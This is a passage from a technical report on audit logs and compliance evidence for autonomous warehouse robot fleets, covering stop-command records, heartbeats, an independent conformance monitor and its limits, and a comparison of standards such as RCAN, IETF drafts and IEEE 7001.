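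| Robot | What the records contain | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AMR-03 | Stop received and applied, and a ceiling camera shows it standing still | It stopped |
| AMR-11 | Stop received and applied, no measurement of movement | Its controller reported a stop, and nobody checked |
| AMR-19 | Stop received and refused, because it was crossing a fire door | It may have kept moving |
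| AMR-31 | No reply within five seconds | Unknown |

AMR-31 may have lost its connection, or it may have stopped and failed to send the reply. Abak recommends recording that the deadline passed without a reply, which at least preserves the information the fleet software had at that moment. A later reader could mistake a blank line for success.

Abak's draft doesn't claim to prove physical effects. Even its seventh fact concerns the state of the software, such as a task that no longer sends commands. A robot's physical effects have to be measured separately, because a cart can keep rolling down a ramp after its program stops, so the table relies on the camera.

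### How to notice missing data

Sequence numbers expose missing entries. If an insurer receives AMR-22's entries 511, 512 and 514, someone has withheld or lost entry 513. A hash chain would also break there, but sequence numbers can reveal losses that the chain misses. The robot can number each message before sending it, while the site gateway builds the chain from the messages that arrive. If the wireless network drops message 513, the gateway's chain will be unbroken, and only the robot's numbering will reveal the loss.

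An auditor also has to check where the numbering starts. The first entry of each session in Sharif's format has no previous hash, so an auditor couldn't tell from the links between entries that someone had deleted a whole session. To make such deletions detectable, a site can number its sessions as well as its entries, or keep one chain running through restarts.

A robot that logs nothing may have nothing to report or may have stopped recording. The heartbeat entries proposed after the staged exoskeleton accident help auditors tell which. If AMR-22 sends one every 10 seconds and its log jumps from 14:32:10 to 14:35:40, 20 heartbeats are missing. The auditor then knows to look for a flat battery, a lost connection or a cable that someone pulled, although the gap doesn't show which.

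The heartbeat should contain more than "alive", such as the number of the last entry and the time of the scanner's last scan. The record would then distinguish a healthy robot from one whose scanner has frozen while its main computer still works. For 40 robots running 16 hours a day, heartbeats of 200 bytes every 10 seconds take about 17 gigabytes a year, which costs almost nothing to store.

RCAN requires a robot that loses its heartbeat to enter a safe stop and log the network loss as the cause. RCAN's *Safety Conformance* sets the default timeout at 10 seconds without a signal from the robot's main computer. An AMR moving at 1.4 m/s can travel 14 m in that time, so its safety scanner still has to protect people. According to the specification, a limit below 5 seconds may cause needless stops on slow hardware.

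Neither sequence numbers nor heartbeats reveal an event that the robot failed to notice.

### The Independent Conformance Monitor

One way to catch such failures is to have something other than the robot check its behaviour. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed, specifies such a component, called the Independent Conformance Monitor. Each of its eleven requirements follows from a legal obligation or a physical constraint and comes with a test that a third party can carry out. The preprint also derives three limits on what any such monitor can do.

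The monitor responds too slowly to be part of the control loop. Suppose it needs two seconds to collect a robot's position from the network and a camera, compare the two and reach a result. An AMR driving at 1.2 m/s covers 2.4 m in that time, more than twice the 1.08 m it needs to stop. The monitor can record that the robot broke a rule, but the scanner has to prevent the collision. Keeping the monitor out of the loop also means that a fault in it can't interfere with the safety stop.

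The second limit is calibration. Averaging more measurements reduces only random errors, so it can't reveal every small deviation. Suppose a ceiling camera measures speed with a random error of 0.05 m/s. Over 10,000 independent readings, the random error of the average shrinks to 0.0005 m/s. But if the camera also reads 3% too low, the average will be 3% too low as well. A robot driving at 1.23 m/s in a 1.2 m/s zone would be measured at 1.19 m/s and would pass. An auditor who reads "10,000 measurements, no violation" therefore also needs the date and accuracy of the last calibration.

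A monitor can also start from a bad baseline, the reference that many checks compare the robot against. The preprint warns that a baseline taken while the robot is still settling, such as just after it switches on, can disable a check without any sign in the record.

For example, a monitor might raise an alarm when a wheel motor draws twice its normal current, which can mean that the wheel is jamming. The motor normally draws 5 amps, so the alarm should go off at 10. But the motor briefly draws 20 amps during start-up. If the monitor takes its baseline then, the alarm threshold moves to 40 amps, which the motor can't reach because its own electronics cut the power at 30. A jamming wheel that draws 15 amps will never trigger the alarm, and the log will contain only passed checks.

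A site can reduce this risk by waiting for the readings to settle and by writing the baseline into the governance record, so an engineer can see that 20 amps makes no sense. It can also test the check by creating a fault on purpose. Mih applies the same principle to software that verifies records, requiring each check to refuse a record with a known defect and accept the same record without the defect.

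The preprint states that it offers no empirical validation. The limits it derives from physics and arithmetic are probably sound, but it contains no evidence that a working monitor would catch a non-conforming robot or that a third party could run the eleven tests at a reasonable cost. It also counts the AI Act among the laws that attach consequences to missing evidence, although most of the Act's high-risk rules had stopped applying directly to machinery about two weeks earlier. The legal argument is stronger for the product liability directive, which includes a presumption of a defect.

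### Published schemes

RCAN is the most relevant scheme for robots because it includes tests that a site can run. At its basic level, each audit entry must contain the sender of a command, the robot's address, the time, a message number, the event and the outcome. The middle level adds the safe stop and the protected chain. It also lets a site block commands when the AI's confidence is below a set minimum, such as 0.5. At the top level, each entry must also record the AI model, its provider and its confidence, and some actions wait in a queue until a person with the right role approves them.

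The basic list lacks several fields from the sample entry, notably the safety configuration, the operating mode and the rule in force. An investigator could learn from the basic fields who sent AMR-22 into aisle 7, but not that its protective field was too short. The test for these fields also checks only that they are present, not that their contents are true.

The operator runs the RCAN tests on its own robot, and the project's template for a compliance statement has the operator sign a declaration that the deployment conforms. ROBOT.md's *EU AI Act Compliance*, which describes tools for the same specification, states that "Conformance is not certification." Others can rerun the tests from the signed files, but the 2026 plans of the foundation behind the project do not include audits by an outside body. The evidence goes into a transparency log, so outsiders can check more than a signed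 statement.

Buyers should be careful with the scheme's legal claims. RCAN's template for assessing conformity with the AI Act lists autonomous robots among the Act's high-risk uses, but *ARC* (2026), a separate governance proposal for robots, correctly notes that working near people doesn't by itself make a robot high-risk. The template and Sharif's draft both use August 2026 as the starting date, which EU lawmakers have since postponed.

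The IETF drafts are at an earlier stage. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind, Birkholz and Dingle requested a session at an IETF meeting to start a working group on audit records, but the IETF declined on 6 July 2026. The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, last updated on 7 September, is an individual draft with no formal standing. Sahu (2026), in *Agent Action Receipts*, lists several competing drafts that link or sign agents' records, and does not claim that either technique is new.

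Mih tries to make such records work together, which matters when several companies each hold part of the evidence. Software can check whether one record refers correctly to another, and whether the results together satisfy a written rule. It can't infer that the maker's "AUTO-2" and the warehouse's "supervised" mean the same operating mode. Someone has to list such equivalents in advance, and the software must not treat an unlisted term as a success. The draft leaves important parts for later, including the format of the rules.

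IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets levels of transparency for different groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. An assessor can grade a system against these levels. A site could use the standard to decide how much an investigator should be able to find out, but it would need another scheme to keep the record, because IEEE 7001 doesn't prescribe a log format or a way to detect edits.

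| Scheme | What it records | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAN | Commands, senders and outcomes, plus the AI model at the top level | The operator, with public test software | Usable now, self-declared |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission | An auditor who need not trust the agent | Individual draft |
| Sharif | Each action of a software agent, with refusals and overrides | Anyone who can recompute the chain | Individual draft, revised after comments from implementers |
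| Abak | Whether a stop or similar instruction arrived and took effect | Software that compares both sides' records | Individual draft |
| Mih | Nothing itself, since it tests records from other schemes | A third party with no stake in the outcome | Individual draft, with some trials between implementations |
| Independent Conformance Monitor | How a robot behaved, measured from outside its control loop | A third party | Preprint, no empirical validation |
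| IEEE 7001 | No log of its own, only levels of transparency | An assessor | Published voluntary standard |

Technical checks don't settle who has the authority to make them. *ARC* proposes digital credentials for robots that outsiders could verify, which would require a register of trusted issuers and a way to withdraw credentials. Accredited private bodies, industry or public-interest groups, national regulators, or some combination of these could run the scheme. The proposal leaves that choice to public consultation and asks regulators to treat the scheme as something to test and comment on, not as a recognised way to comply. A warehouse that buys such a system today can show an insurer that nobody has altered the record, but it can't point to an official body that has approved the scheme.
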